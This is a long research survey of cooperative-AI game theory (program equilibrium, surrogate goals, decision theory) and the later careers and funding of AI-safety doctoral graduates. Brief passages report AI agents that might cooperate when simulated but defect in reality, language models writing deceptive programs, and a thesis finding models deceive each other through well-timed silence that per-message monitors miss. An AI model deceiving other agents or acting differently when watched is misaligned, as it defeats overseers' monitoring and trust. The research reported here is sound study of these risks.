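
### Cooperating by simulating the opponent

It would be better to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other and neither ever finishes.

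Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small change. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. With ε = 0.1, the average payoffs are:

| Opponent | How often Oesterheld's program cooperates | Its payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | Always | 3 | 3 |
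| Always defects | 10% of the time | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Always cooperates | Always | 3 | 3 |

When the program plays against a copy of itself, it has a 10% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the copy, which follows the same rule, and does whatever the copy does. The chain contains nine simulations on average and has about a 0.5% chance of reaching 50 or more. The last program in the chain cooperates, so every program above it does too.

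To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent defects with probability *q*. It gains *q* from taking the 1 more often. But Oesterheld's program now cooperates with probability 1 − 0.9*q*, so the opponent's average payoff is

3 × (1 − 0.9*q*) + *q* = 3 − 1.7*q*

The opponent therefore does best by never defecting. With a smaller ε, the program would lose less to defectors but take longer to run. When ε = 0.01, two copies playing each other run 99 simulations on average.

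The last row of the table bothered Filan, because a program facing an unconditional cooperator could get 4 by defecting. Oesterheld replied that submitting such a cooperator may be less naive than it looks, because its author might have picked it at random from a ladder of programs. The first program in the ladder always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that defects against the first therefore loses the cooperation of the second. This is a good reason for caution when the cooperator's author knows the theory, but Oesterheld accepts that in a real tournament an unconditional cooperator is more likely to be a mistake and worth trying to exploit.

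An older approach uses proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such programs find the proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The programs don't need identical code, but they must be able to prove things about their opponent, which is probably not possible if the opponent is a large neural network. Simulation only requires being able to run the opponent.

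Oesterheld (2022) explains in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that programs from the two approaches also cooperate with each other. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too" can easily prove this about the simulating program, because the simulating program either cooperates at once or copies its opponent's action. Both programs therefore cooperate.

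### Three or more players

With three players, a program simulates two opponents, and each of those simulations can start two more. With ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop. The chance that they ever finish is one in nine.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and ε is 0.1. The first number below ε is the third, so each program acts as if it were in the third round of a repeated game. To find out what happened in the first round, it runs every program on the list with the first two numbers removed. That list starts with 0.04, so those programs act without running further simulations. To find out what happened in the second round, it removes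 only the first number. All the simulations stop at the same place in the list, and no program can detect whether it is being simulated.

The program then responds to this imaginary history. It can, for example, punish whichever player defected first, which Oesterheld's original program couldn't do because it had only one previous action to respond to. Cooper and colleagues prove that this method can sustain any payoffs the players could produce together, as long as each player gets strictly more than their guaranteed minimum. The method is also reasonably fast, provided each program stores its simulation results to avoid repeating the simulations.

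Sharing a random list requires more coordination between the players, who must all use it in the same way. A program that secretly uses other random numbers may have to be punished. If players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still finish, but their interaction no longer corresponds neatly to a repeated game.

Without a shared list, some cooperation is impossible. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third one does.

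Suppose the first pirate's program defects 75% of the time. The other two simulate it with different random numbers, so each independently detects the defection at most 75% of the time. Both hire a lawyer in only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of cases. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation alone cannot keep all three pirates cooperating.

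Running more simulations sometimes helps. Suppose you have $3 and can keep it or send it to another player, which doubles it to $6. The other player's program then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If your program simulates theirs once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, the other player can profit by keeping everything a quarter of the time. They receive the money in 75% of cases and keep $3 of it on average, so they average $2.25 overall, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If your program runs two simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, a player using the same strategy receives the money only 56% of the time and averages $1.69.

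The paper appeared at AAAI in 2025. It leaves open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### Safe Pareto improvements

All these theorems allow many equilibria, and the players may prefer different ones. If each program plays only for the equilibrium its owner prefers, both players can end up worse off than in either equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, listed under 2021 in Conitzer's CV, looks for a way to reduce this loss without deciding who should get what.

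Suppose two companies send AI negotiators to divide the profits from a joint project. Each negotiator can demand or concede. If one demands and the other concedes, the company whose negotiator demands gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both concede, each company gets 5. If both demand, a lawsuit costs each company 10. The companies trust their negotiators but don't know what the negotiators will do.

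The owners could agree to replace the lawsuit with arbitration that gives each company 1. But the negotiators would then have less to fear from a clash and might make demands more often. An owner who would have got 7 could end up with 1. So the owners also instruct their negotiators to treat arbitration as if it cost 10.

The negotiators now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The owners get the same result in three of the four cases and 11 more each in the fourth. If the negotiators would have clashed 10% of the time, each owner gains 1.1 on average, but the owners don't have to know how likely a clash was to see that neither can lose. By contrast, an agreement to always split the profits equally would hurt an owner whose negotiator would have got 7.

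This depends on the negotiators playing two games the same way when only the labels differ. That seems reasonable for a program that follows its instructions, but less so for one that takes into account that arbitration is harmless. Each owner also has to trust that the other has given the agreed instructions. The improvement is easy to find here, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that finding one in general is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

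*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a later paper by Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld, deals with the problem of trust. It considers promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, without reading anyone's instructions. For instance, the players might promise to convert the result of a game with no consequences of its own into real actions, and then announce their moves in that game. In the example above, the negotiators would announce "demand" or "concede", and the owners would go to arbitration if both announced "demand".

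### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that one party can make alone, by giving its representative an additional goal. Tobias Baumann, who writes about how future technology could cause large-scale suffering, had proposed the idea earlier as protection against threats.

Suppose a blackmailer demands 20 from a company and threatens to destroy a database worth 100. The company's AI negotiator pays 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time, and the blackmailer always carries out the threat after a refusal. The company's expected loss is

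0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44

Now the company makes its negotiator care about a worthless file exactly as much as about the database. If the blackmailer threatens the file instead, the negotiator still pays 70% of the time, so the blackmailer still gets 14 on average. But the company loses only that 14, because losing the file does it no harm.

The blackmailer needs some reason to threaten the file instead of the database, for example that the file is slightly easier to destroy. The negotiator must also respond to both threats the same way. If it refused more often when the file was at stake, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the database. If it paid more often, the company might attract more blackmail. It is hard to make a person care about a worthless file, but it may be possible with a program, and the blackmailer might be able to verify that the program cares.

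### Choosing when others reason as you do

Program equilibrium describes which program a designer should submit but, as Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge, not how that program should reason. An evidential reasoner cooperates with a near-copy of itself, while a causal reasoner defects, but philosophers have given engineers little guidance on how to build either. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, one common learning method behaves more like a causal reasoner, and researchers have found others that behave more like an evidential one.

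Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against the causal theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and you can buy one or neither. The seller has predicted your choice with 75% accuracy and has put $3 in each box they predicted you would not buy.

At least one box must contain $3, so the buyer must think that at least one of them has a 50% or better chance of containing it. Buying that box can't change what is inside, so a causal reasoner values it at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1. But three times out of four, the seller has predicted the purchase and left the box empty. The buyer therefore gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. An evidential reasoner expects this loss and buys nothing.

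The argument assumes that you can't make yourself unpredictable. If you chose a box by tossing a coin, the seller would be right at most half the time, and you would gain at least 50 cents on average by buying. A program can't do this if the seller can also see its random numbers.

Evidential decision theory also has difficulties, and Conitzer described one in 2015 in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss.

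Another paper in this line, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), is by Oesterheld, Conitzer and Abram Demski, who was then at MIRI. It drops the usual assumption that a rational agent can work out every logical consequence of what it knows, an assumption that causes contradictions when other agents are predicting that agent. The paper's agent keeps testing hypotheses about which choices bring high rewards, and follows those that predict the rewards correctly. Oesterheld has also written about scoring rules for decisions.

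### Agents that forget

An agent may not know which of several copies it is or, if its memory has been erased, whether it has faced the same situation before. Game theorists study both problems as imperfect recall, which became the main subject of Emanuel Tewolde's early papers with Oesterheld and Conitzer.

The standard example is a driver who has to pass two identical exits and can't remember whether the first one has gone by. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Because the exits look the same, the driver needs one rule for both. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the expected payoff is

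4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1, and always leaving is worth 0.

Will a driver who arrives at an exit still want to follow this plan? The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so one natural estimate is that this is the first exit with probability 3/5. A causal reasoner holds the choice at the other exit fixed. Leaving now is worth

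3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, since the driver will then leave at the second one a third of the time, and 1 at the second:

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two options are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. The causal reasoner might have abandoned it with a different estimate of the probabilities. An evidential reasoner needs a different estimate because it also treats its current choice as evidence about its choice at the other exit.

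In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Paul Goldberg show that finding the best plan in any such game amounts to maximising a polynomial like the one above, which is NP-hard in general. Finding a plan that an evidential reasoner would stick to is also NP-hard. Finding one for a causal reasoner is probably easier, though still not easy. In 2024, they and other colleagues extended the analysis to several players. A 2025 paper from much the same group studies how hard it is to detect interchangeable players or actions in a game, and to find equilibria that treat them alike.

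These theorems would interest a game theorist who had never worried about AI. But Conitzer and Oesterheld connect the subject to AI, because software is easy to copy and an agent's uncertainty about which copy it is could help it cooperate.

### If agents can't read each other's code

The obvious objection to program equilibrium is that companies keep their code secret. Trading firms already use programs against each other, but as Oesterheld notes, they don't want competitors to know how those programs work. Even if a company published a large neural network, nobody could tell what it would do by reading its billions of parameters.

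One reply is that simulating an agent doesn't require anyone to understand its code. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some utility to simulate the other. They found that simulation can help both players if the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first can't trust the second. In some other games, it leaves both worse off. However, their model and Cooper's both depend on the simulated agent behaving as it would in reality. An agent that could recognise a simulation might cooperate in it and then defect in the real game.

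Agents may also be able to cooperate without seeing each other's full code. In a paper on similarity-based cooperation, Oesterheld and others let each player see only a measure of how similar the two programs are. Oesterheld told Filan that this can be enough for cooperation and, under some conditions, leaves only good equilibria. He suggested that language models already allow this kind of partial knowledge, since you might know the prompt someone gave a model but not the model's weights.

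Tests with language models give these replies some support. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues asked many models about Newcomb's problem and related cases, including games against similar agents. Models that did better on the questions with clear answers also leaned more towards evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. Such models might cooperate with copies of themselves without reading any code, although they may not act as they answered when something is at stake.

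In 2025, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs to play against each other. Each side could read the other's program. Some models wrote cooperative programs and others wrote deceptive ones. This partly answers the objection about neural networks, because an unreadable model can still commit itself to a short, readable program. The commitment works only if the program controls what happens, as it might in an automated contract.

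### Where the questions came from

Oesterheld developed two of his best-known ideas before his PhD, at the Foundational Research Institute, a nonprofit now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. It works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, among other possible causes of extreme suffering. The first idea is a program that simulates its opponent, which he described in a sole-authored 2018 article still hosted on the center's website. Jessica Taylor of MIRI had independently described a similar program that consults a reflective oracle, a device Leike's thesis also uses.

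The second is multiverse-wide cooperation, from a long paper the institute published in 2017. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many distant agents who reason much as you do. You can't affect them, but in evidential decision theory your choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose you could do 1 unit of good by your own values or 3 by the values of one such agent, who faces the same choice in reverse. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and Oesterheld argues that you should help the other agent because your doing so is evidence that they are helping you. The conclusion depends on evidential decision theory, on the existence of such agents, and on your ability to guess their values.

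Others in the group joined by a similar route. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Emery Cooper as a research fellow in 2020 and Sauerberg in 2022, as well as Oxford's Lewis Hammond in 2021. Cooper began the work on simulation-based programs while employed at the Center and finished it at Carnegie Mellon.

Conitzer had done related work before he encountered the nonprofit's questions through Oesterheld. He was already an established game theorist at Duke, and his 2015 papers on Sleeping Beauty dealt with evidential reasoning and with agents that forget. He and Oesterheld were publishing together by 2021, while Conitzer was still at Duke.

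In 2022, Conitzer returned to Carnegie Mellon, where he had done his PhD. The university's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* announced that he would lead the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), funded by two outside organisations. One of them, the Cooperative AI Foundation, described the goal as a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. In a 2023 talk, Conitzer said the lab was especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", and in how the differences between AI systems and people might help avoid them.

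*Foundations of Cooperative AI* sets out the lab's agenda. Besides repeated games, copies and readable code, it covers disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options in a way the others can verify. Its first sentence places the paper in the field of AI safety, so the lab is open about its motive.

Oesterheld became the lab's assistant director while still a student. He had probably finished his PhD by December 2025, when MATS described it as complete. Tewolde was still a doctoral student when he won a fellowship in 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

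Some of the newer work in Conitzer's group is experimental. *The Structure of Deception in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a master's thesis he advised with Zhijing Jin, finds that language models deceive each other in several ways. One is staying silent at the right moment, which a monitor can't detect if it checks each message separately.

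## Where the graduates went and whether they kept the subject

The careers of seven thesis authors are fairly easy to follow. Three work at nonprofits or institutes, including Oesterheld, who is now at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Two work at AI companies, Cohen is a postdoctoral researcher, and only Hadfield-Menell has a faculty post.

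| Author | First job after the thesis | Latest known job | Outcome | Recent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT | Associate professor, MIT | Faculty post | Testing AI models, human feedback, oversight |
| Leike | Postdoc, FHI | Alignment team co-lead, Anthropic | AI company | Training models on tasks people can't easily judge |
| Everitt | DeepMind | Google DeepMind | AI company | Causal theory of agents, human agency |
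| Carey | Optiver, a trading firm | Research manager, MATS | Nonprofit or institute | Managing research; measuring AI progress |
| Fox | London Initiative for Safe AI | Schmidt Sciences | Nonprofit or institute | Leading a research programme on AI safety |
| Oesterheld | Redwood Research | Redwood Research | Nonprofit or institute | How AI models reason about questions nobody can check |
| Cohen | Postdoc, Berkeley | Postdoc, Berkeley | Other | Designs for agents and predictors that stay safe |

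The table leaves out Catt and Skalse because it is unclear where either works now. If both were at AI companies, the count there would rise to four of nine and companies would be the most common destination.

Four of the seven graduates in the table kept the subject of their thesis, by a generous test based on papers rather than job titles. Hadfield-Menell, Everitt, Cohen and Oesterheld have each co-written at least one new paper since the start of 2025 on a problem from the thesis or a closely related one. Leike, Carey and Fox still work on AI safety, but by other methods. Carey seems to have left both the thesis subject and AI safety for a while when working at Optiver.

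Only Cohen and Everitt still work mainly on their thesis subjects, though Everitt has largely moved from reward tampering to the broader question of what makes something an agent.

Seven people are too few for percentages to mean much, since one person changing jobs moves any share by 14 points. They are also easier to trace than most graduates, because people who stay in AI safety tend to have profiles on the websites of institutes and mentoring programmes, while someone who leaves for a bank often has none. Carey's time at Optiver appears in MATS's *Ryan Carey* only because Carey came back. The list also favours people who stayed, because some authors qualified through what they later said publicly about safety.

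### Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

Hadfield-Menell took a master's degree at MIT before going to Berkeley. He returned to MIT as an assistant professor in 2021 (CHAI, 2021) and now runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. His page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, describes three lines of research: examining the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and designing institutions and multi-agent systems for oversight. The work on human feedback is the closest to his thesis.

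The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025 on its website, only one of which has assistance games in its title. Stephen Casper, who did his doctorate in the group, is an author of 20 of the 31. His early papers are about finding inputs that fool neural networks and using them to work out what the networks have learned. Later ones are about audits and policy, and one argues that auditors can't assess a model rigorously if all they can do is send it questions.

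Other students stay closer to economics, which was also a large part of Hadfield-Menell's thesis. Phillip Christoffersen and Andreas Haupt study agents that can sign binding contracts to transfer reward. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where a player can take 1 or give the other 3, suppose both players agree that anyone who takes must pay the other 2. A player who takes while the other gives then gets 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from mutual giving. Giving is now the better choice whatever the other player does. Oesterheld studied the same problem at Carnegie Mellon, but this solution relies on someone to enforce the contract instead of on readable code.

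Rachel Ma has kept closest to assistance games. She describes herself in *Rachel Ma* as a third-year doctoral student who wants AI systems to adapt to what individual people prefer. She is first author of the group's 2025 paper on "open-universe" assistance games, in which the possible goals aren't fixed in advance, and of an earlier one on inferring goals from open-ended conversation. A system that could learn goals nobody had listed would help with Carey's objection that a robot can't learn a goal its designers left out, though it would still have to correctly interpret what people told it.

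Casper is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy. He works on AI safeguards, incidents and governance, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper*. So Hadfield-Menell's move helped establish AI safety at other universities, but his students mostly took up the concern about safety, using new methods rather than the mathematics of assistance games.

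### Leike and human feedback

Leike spent six months as a postdoc at FHI before joining DeepMind, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*. The selected publications on Leike's homepage, *About me*, list nothing between the 2016 thesis and a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. The thesis takes the agent's reward as given, while the 2017 paper is about where to get a reward that nobody can write down.

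In the 2017 method, people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that predict those choices, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. If the network gives the clips total rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 73%

If people prefer the first clip less often than that, training brings the two rewards closer together. Emmons and colleagues used the same formula for a person who makes mistakes.

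In 2018 Leike, Everitt and others set out a plan to extend training on a learned reward to harder tasks. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and worked on ChatGPT and InstructGPT, which used the method to train language models to follow instructions. The method became a standard way to train AI systems. Cohen later criticised the safeguards used in this kind of training, because a model can exploit the learned reward while seeming to stay close to human text.

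Leike's later papers deal with models whose answers people can no longer judge. One tests whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker model's unreliable labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a more capable machine. Another describes training language models to point out bugs in code that human reviewers might miss.

Leike became co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2024. MATS's *Jan Leike* describes him as co-leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead, so Leike's title may be out of date, or the two may share the role.

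Leike is the best example for the view that the theses mainly trained people who then left. None of this later work requires AIXI, and a researcher with a different doctorate could have done it. But Leike kept working on safety, and few people who stayed at universities have had as much influence on how companies train their models.

### Everitt at DeepMind

Everitt's work changed more gradually. The causal diagrams he used to analyse reward tampering became the basis of his work with Carey and Fox. Those diagrams require someone to decide which parts of a system to mark as an agent's decisions, and he turned to that problem next.

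A 2023 paper by Everitt and colleagues defines an agent causally, roughly as something that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rat that presses a lever for food is an agent, because it would stop if it had learned that the lever did nothing. A vending machine isn't, because it would still drop a can when someone paid even if cans were useless to everyone.

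Everitt has also continued the work on what an agent must know about its environment. His theorem with Richens showed that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with a wide range of changes. Everitt (2025, *Tom Everitt*) reports that an agent needs less causal knowledge to do many different tasks in an unchanged environment. For example, a gardening robot can do plenty of useful work knowing only that wilted leaves and dry soil go together. If a disease starts to wilt the leaves, the robot also has to know that dry soil was only one possible cause. ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* lists two of Everitt's papers at ICML 2025, one on why general agents need a model of the world and the other on the limits of predicting agents from their behaviour.

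In 2025 Everitt also worked on tests of how goal-directed language models are, meaning how fully they use their abilities for a goal they have been given. For example, a model that can measure blocks accurately and stack them well, but builds a short tower because it measured carelessly, isn't fully using its abilities. These tests are relevant to an old objection to the theses, that theorems about ideal maximisers may not apply to trained systems. A model that often fails to use its abilities doesn't closely resemble the agents in those theorems, though later models may resemble them more.

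In a more recent paper, Everitt and others argue that AI researchers should aim mainly for "human amplification", or systems that extend what people can do and leave them in control. In their view, researchers who measure success by how well a machine replicates human agency will tend to build machines that people delegate to. This is more an argument about priorities than a theorem, but it is related to Everitt's early work, since one way to avoid the dangers of a powerful agent is to build something less like an agent.

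### Cohen at Berkeley and LawZero

Cohen has changed subject the least. CHAI's *Our People* lists him as a postdoc supervised by Russell and mentions some work on regulation to prevent advanced agents from causing human extinction. He is also affiliated with LawZero, the nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI. LawZero's page *Michael Cohen* describes his research as a search, "with some success", for designs that violate the assumptions of his argument about reward.

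Cohen has worked with Bengio and others on LawZero's "Scientist AI", in which one component generates ideas and a neutral one estimates whether claims are true. One of the two main ingredients LawZero names is transforming the training data to separate facts from statements about them. If a web page calls the earth flat, for example, the model should learn that somebody wrote this, not that the earth is flat.

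The other ingredient is consequence invariance, which means that training gives the model no feedback about what its outputs lead to. Suppose a model predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because the prediction led worried customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded the model for being right, it could learn to make predictions that cause themselves to come true. Without that feedback, training gives it no reason to do so. Cohen's thesis argued that an advanced agent would try to control its reward because it had learned how its actions affect that reward, so this design is meant to keep the model from learning this in the first place. The design doesn't stop people from using the model's predictions to build an agent.

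Cohen, David Hyland and others wrote a related paper on making a predictor safe by making it honest and disinterested, which is listed on Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* page. Hyland, whose Oxford thesis only bordered on the safety question, has since taken it up more directly.

Ebtekar and Cohen returned to the design of safe agents in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (April 2026). Cohen's career is the closest to what supporters of the entry view hope for, though three years after his thesis he still has a temporary research post, and it is at a centre founded to work on safety.

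### Oesterheld, Carey, Fox and Hammond

Oesterheld's job at Redwood is to improve how AI models reason about questions whose answers people can argue about but not check. In MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, he says that AI systems will soon do most important work, including research on their own safety. Companies already have strong reasons to train them to write code, but less reason to train them to reason well about alignment or decision theory. Ordinary training may make that reasoning worse by teaching models to agree with the user.

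Decision theory is still one of the areas he wants models to handle well. He is also interested in how future AI systems will deal with agents they can't communicate with or affect, the subject of his early work on multiverse-wide cooperation. But he expects few of the junior researchers he mentors to be suited to such projects.

Oesterheld has also worked on an experimental study of one idea from Carnegie Mellon. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which he wrote with Filip Sondej and others, describes attempts to give language-model agents a surrogate goal, such as protecting the worthless file that diverts a blackmailer's threats. Sondej and a colleague built the methods and ran the experiments. The work is useful because the original theory assumed that a program would respond to threats against the surrogate goal as it would to threats against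 its real goal, which is hard to guarantee with a language model.

Carey had a medical degree and a master's in bioinformatics before turning to AI safety, and had already worked at MIRI, FHI and OpenAI before starting the doctorate. After the thesis, Carey left the field for a while. A 2025 journal article on incentives, written with Everitt, is the published version of the work behind the thesis, not new research. At MATS, Carey supports other people's projects and is interested in safety theory and in measuring AI progress.

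Fox was research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, which houses researchers from several organisations. He now leads the AI Safety Science programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Hammond, who may not have finished his doctorate, became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation in January 2022 and still held that post in September 2026 (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

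Fox and Hammond may now influence what other people study more through their jobs than through their own papers. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, according to the foundation's *Blog*. Three of the four funders employ someone from the Oxford work on causal games. These ties don't show that Everitt, Fox or Hammond chose the topics, but students who want to work on cooperation between AI agents now have somewhere to apply for funding.

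### How this compares with other AI graduates

AI graduates in general seem more likely to join companies. BAIR (2026) lists 37 of the doctoral graduates from Berkeley's AI research lab, 23 of whom gave a next step. Of those 23, 17 (about 74%) were going to companies, including one who also had a faculty post. Four others were taking academic jobs or fellowships, and the plans of the other two were unclear. The 14 who gave no next step were mostly looking for work, often as research scientists, so the final share joining companies could be higher or lower.

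Only two of the seven thesis authors, including Carey at Optiver, took a first job at a company. If each had a 74% chance of doing so, the chance of two or fewer would be under 2%. If Catt and Skalse both joined companies, the count would be four out of nine, and the chance of four or fewer would be about 6%. The difference is probably real, but one class at one lab is a poor measure of AI graduates everywhere. Many in that class worked on robots or language models, for which companies pay well, and they graduated up to ten years after Leike.

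Alumni of CHAI at Berkeley are a closer comparison, because many of them worked on safety without writing about agent theory. CHAI's page lists jobs for 15 former doctoral students, including Hadfield-Menell. Seven were at companies, five at nonprofits and three in faculty posts. Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis were at Google DeepMind and Sam Toyer at OpenAI. Gleave was at FAR.AI, Filan at MATS, and Lawrence Chan at METR. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who had worked on assistance games with Hadfield-Menell, was a professor at Princeton. The counts are approximate because some entries are out of date, including the one that still lists Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor.

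A notable number of people in both safety groups are at nonprofits, while none of the 23 Berkeley graduates with plans named one. Safety organisations such as Redwood and MATS give graduates in the safety groups an alternative to companies and universities that keeps them working on safety without joining a university department.

Students who care about safety still commonly join companies. BAIR's 2026 class included two of Russell's students. Niklas Lauffer, who had studied AI safety and interactions between agents, was going to Google DeepMind. Hanlin Zhu had worked on reasoning in language models and was going to OpenAI.

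### Whether joining a company ended the academic work

A graduate who joins a company can't take on doctoral students, so a line of university research may end with them. Leike's work on ideal agents seems to have ended in roughly this way, as none of the later papers he selected for his homepage is on the subject.

Everitt's move had nearly the opposite effect. The working group he founded with Carey in late 2020 brought in researchers from Oxford and Toronto, and the Future of Humanity Institute credited it with four papers in major AI conferences and journals. Carey's CV, *Ryan Carey*, lists eleven publications, and Everitt co-authored all seven from 2021 to 2023 but none of the four earlier ones. Carey also spent four months as an intern at DeepMind in 2022. Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox* lists Everitt first among Fox's three supervisors, though the other two were the official ones. The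 Oxford theses would probably have taken a different form if Everitt had stopped publishing when he left ANU.

Carey and Fox both finished their doctorates in 2024, and Everitt wrote his two ICML papers of 2025 with colleagues at DeepMind. A company researcher can mentor doctoral students but can't admit them, so joint work with a university lasts only as long as professors there keep taking on students who want to do it.

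Hadfield-Menell's career also suggests that employers mattered less than it might seem in whether graduates kept the subject. He had a permanent university post and could choose his own students, yet only a small part of his group's research is about assistance games. Over the same period, Everitt wrote several papers on agent theory while working at a company. Language models probably drew more people away from agent theory than company salaries did, since safety researchers could test real systems wherever they worked.

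The theses have also remained useful to people who continue the theory. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 paper cites work by Carey, Everitt, Catt, Skalse, Hadfield-Menell and Cohen himself, six of the nine thesis authors. This is modest evidence of wider influence, because Cohen had worked with Catt and knew several of the others. But it shows that a researcher in 2026 could treat results from Canberra, Oxford and Berkeley as one literature, even though most of the people who produced them now work on something else.

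## Who paid, and whether the subject continued after the grant or the advisor left

Most of the graduates have left the universities where they wrote their theses, so whether research on the subject continues there depends on who supervises and who funds the next students.

### Who paid for the students

Leike had the most conventional funding. ANU scholarships let Leike study "without any financial worries". Workshop and travel money from MIRI and FHI helped Leike meet people with similar interests, but it didn't pay for the years of work on the thesis.

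Two Oxford students relied on AI safety funding for their doctorates. Carey thanks Open Philanthropy for funding that "made my studies possible", and Bostrom for "an intellectual sanctuary at Oxford" before the doctorate began. Skalse thanks the Future of Humanity Institute for "making this research possible in the first place", and the repository record for Skalse's thesis lists the institute's DPhil Scholars Programme as the source of funding (a DPhil is an Oxford PhD).

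The EPSRC, Britain's public funder of engineering and physical science, funded Fox through a grant to a doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), according to the thesis record. Such a centre admits a group of students each year, teaches them courses and supports research across a broad field, so Fox could work on causal games without asking a safety funder to approve the topic.

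Public money also funded work in Canberra. Catt credits a grant from the Australian Research Council, which also helped pay for Cohen's work on the pessimistic agent. The record for Cohen's thesis lists no funder.

Hadfield-Menell lists support for his thesis from a Berkeley fellowship, the National Science Foundation, CHAI, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and US defence funders. Some of these wanted to support AI safety in particular, while the National Science Foundation and the military fund many kinds of computer science. With so many funders, losing any one of them would probably not have stopped the thesis.

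People worried about AI provided at least part of Oesterheld's funding. His Future of Life Institute profile lists him in the "Class of 2023", which probably means he held the institute's PhD fellowship. AI safety funding also supported his lab at Carnegie Mellon.

We can only guess what these students would have done without the money. Carey and Skalse may well be right that they couldn't have done the work without it, though students have every reason to be generous in their acknowledgements. Leike would very likely have written a thesis about AIXI without any help from MIRI. The AIMS grant would have paid for some student anyway, but perhaps one who worked on robots or cameras.

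### Who paid for the advisors

A scholarship ends when the student who holds it leaves, but a grant to an advisor or a research centre can pay for several students in a row. A grant also gives the advisor a reason to look for people who want to work on the topic.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023) describes a $276,000 award to Hutter. In the abstract, Hutter suggests that controlling a superintelligent agent might be the century's most significant existential risk. He then lists the gaps in his own theory: its ideal agent does not model itself reliably, deals with only one agent at a time and does not explore safely, and researchers do not understand well how to give it goals that match human values. Leike worked on settings with several agents, Everitt on self-modification and faulty goals, and Catt on safe exploration.

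The abstract is good evidence that Hutter adopted the safety question himself and did more than tolerate students who asked it. He was applying to a funder that cares about existential risk, so he had a reason to stress it. But the gaps he lists are specific and closely match the theses.

The award was small for a research programme. If a doctoral student costs $50,000 a year, it would pay for about five and a half years, enough for one doctorate and the start of another.

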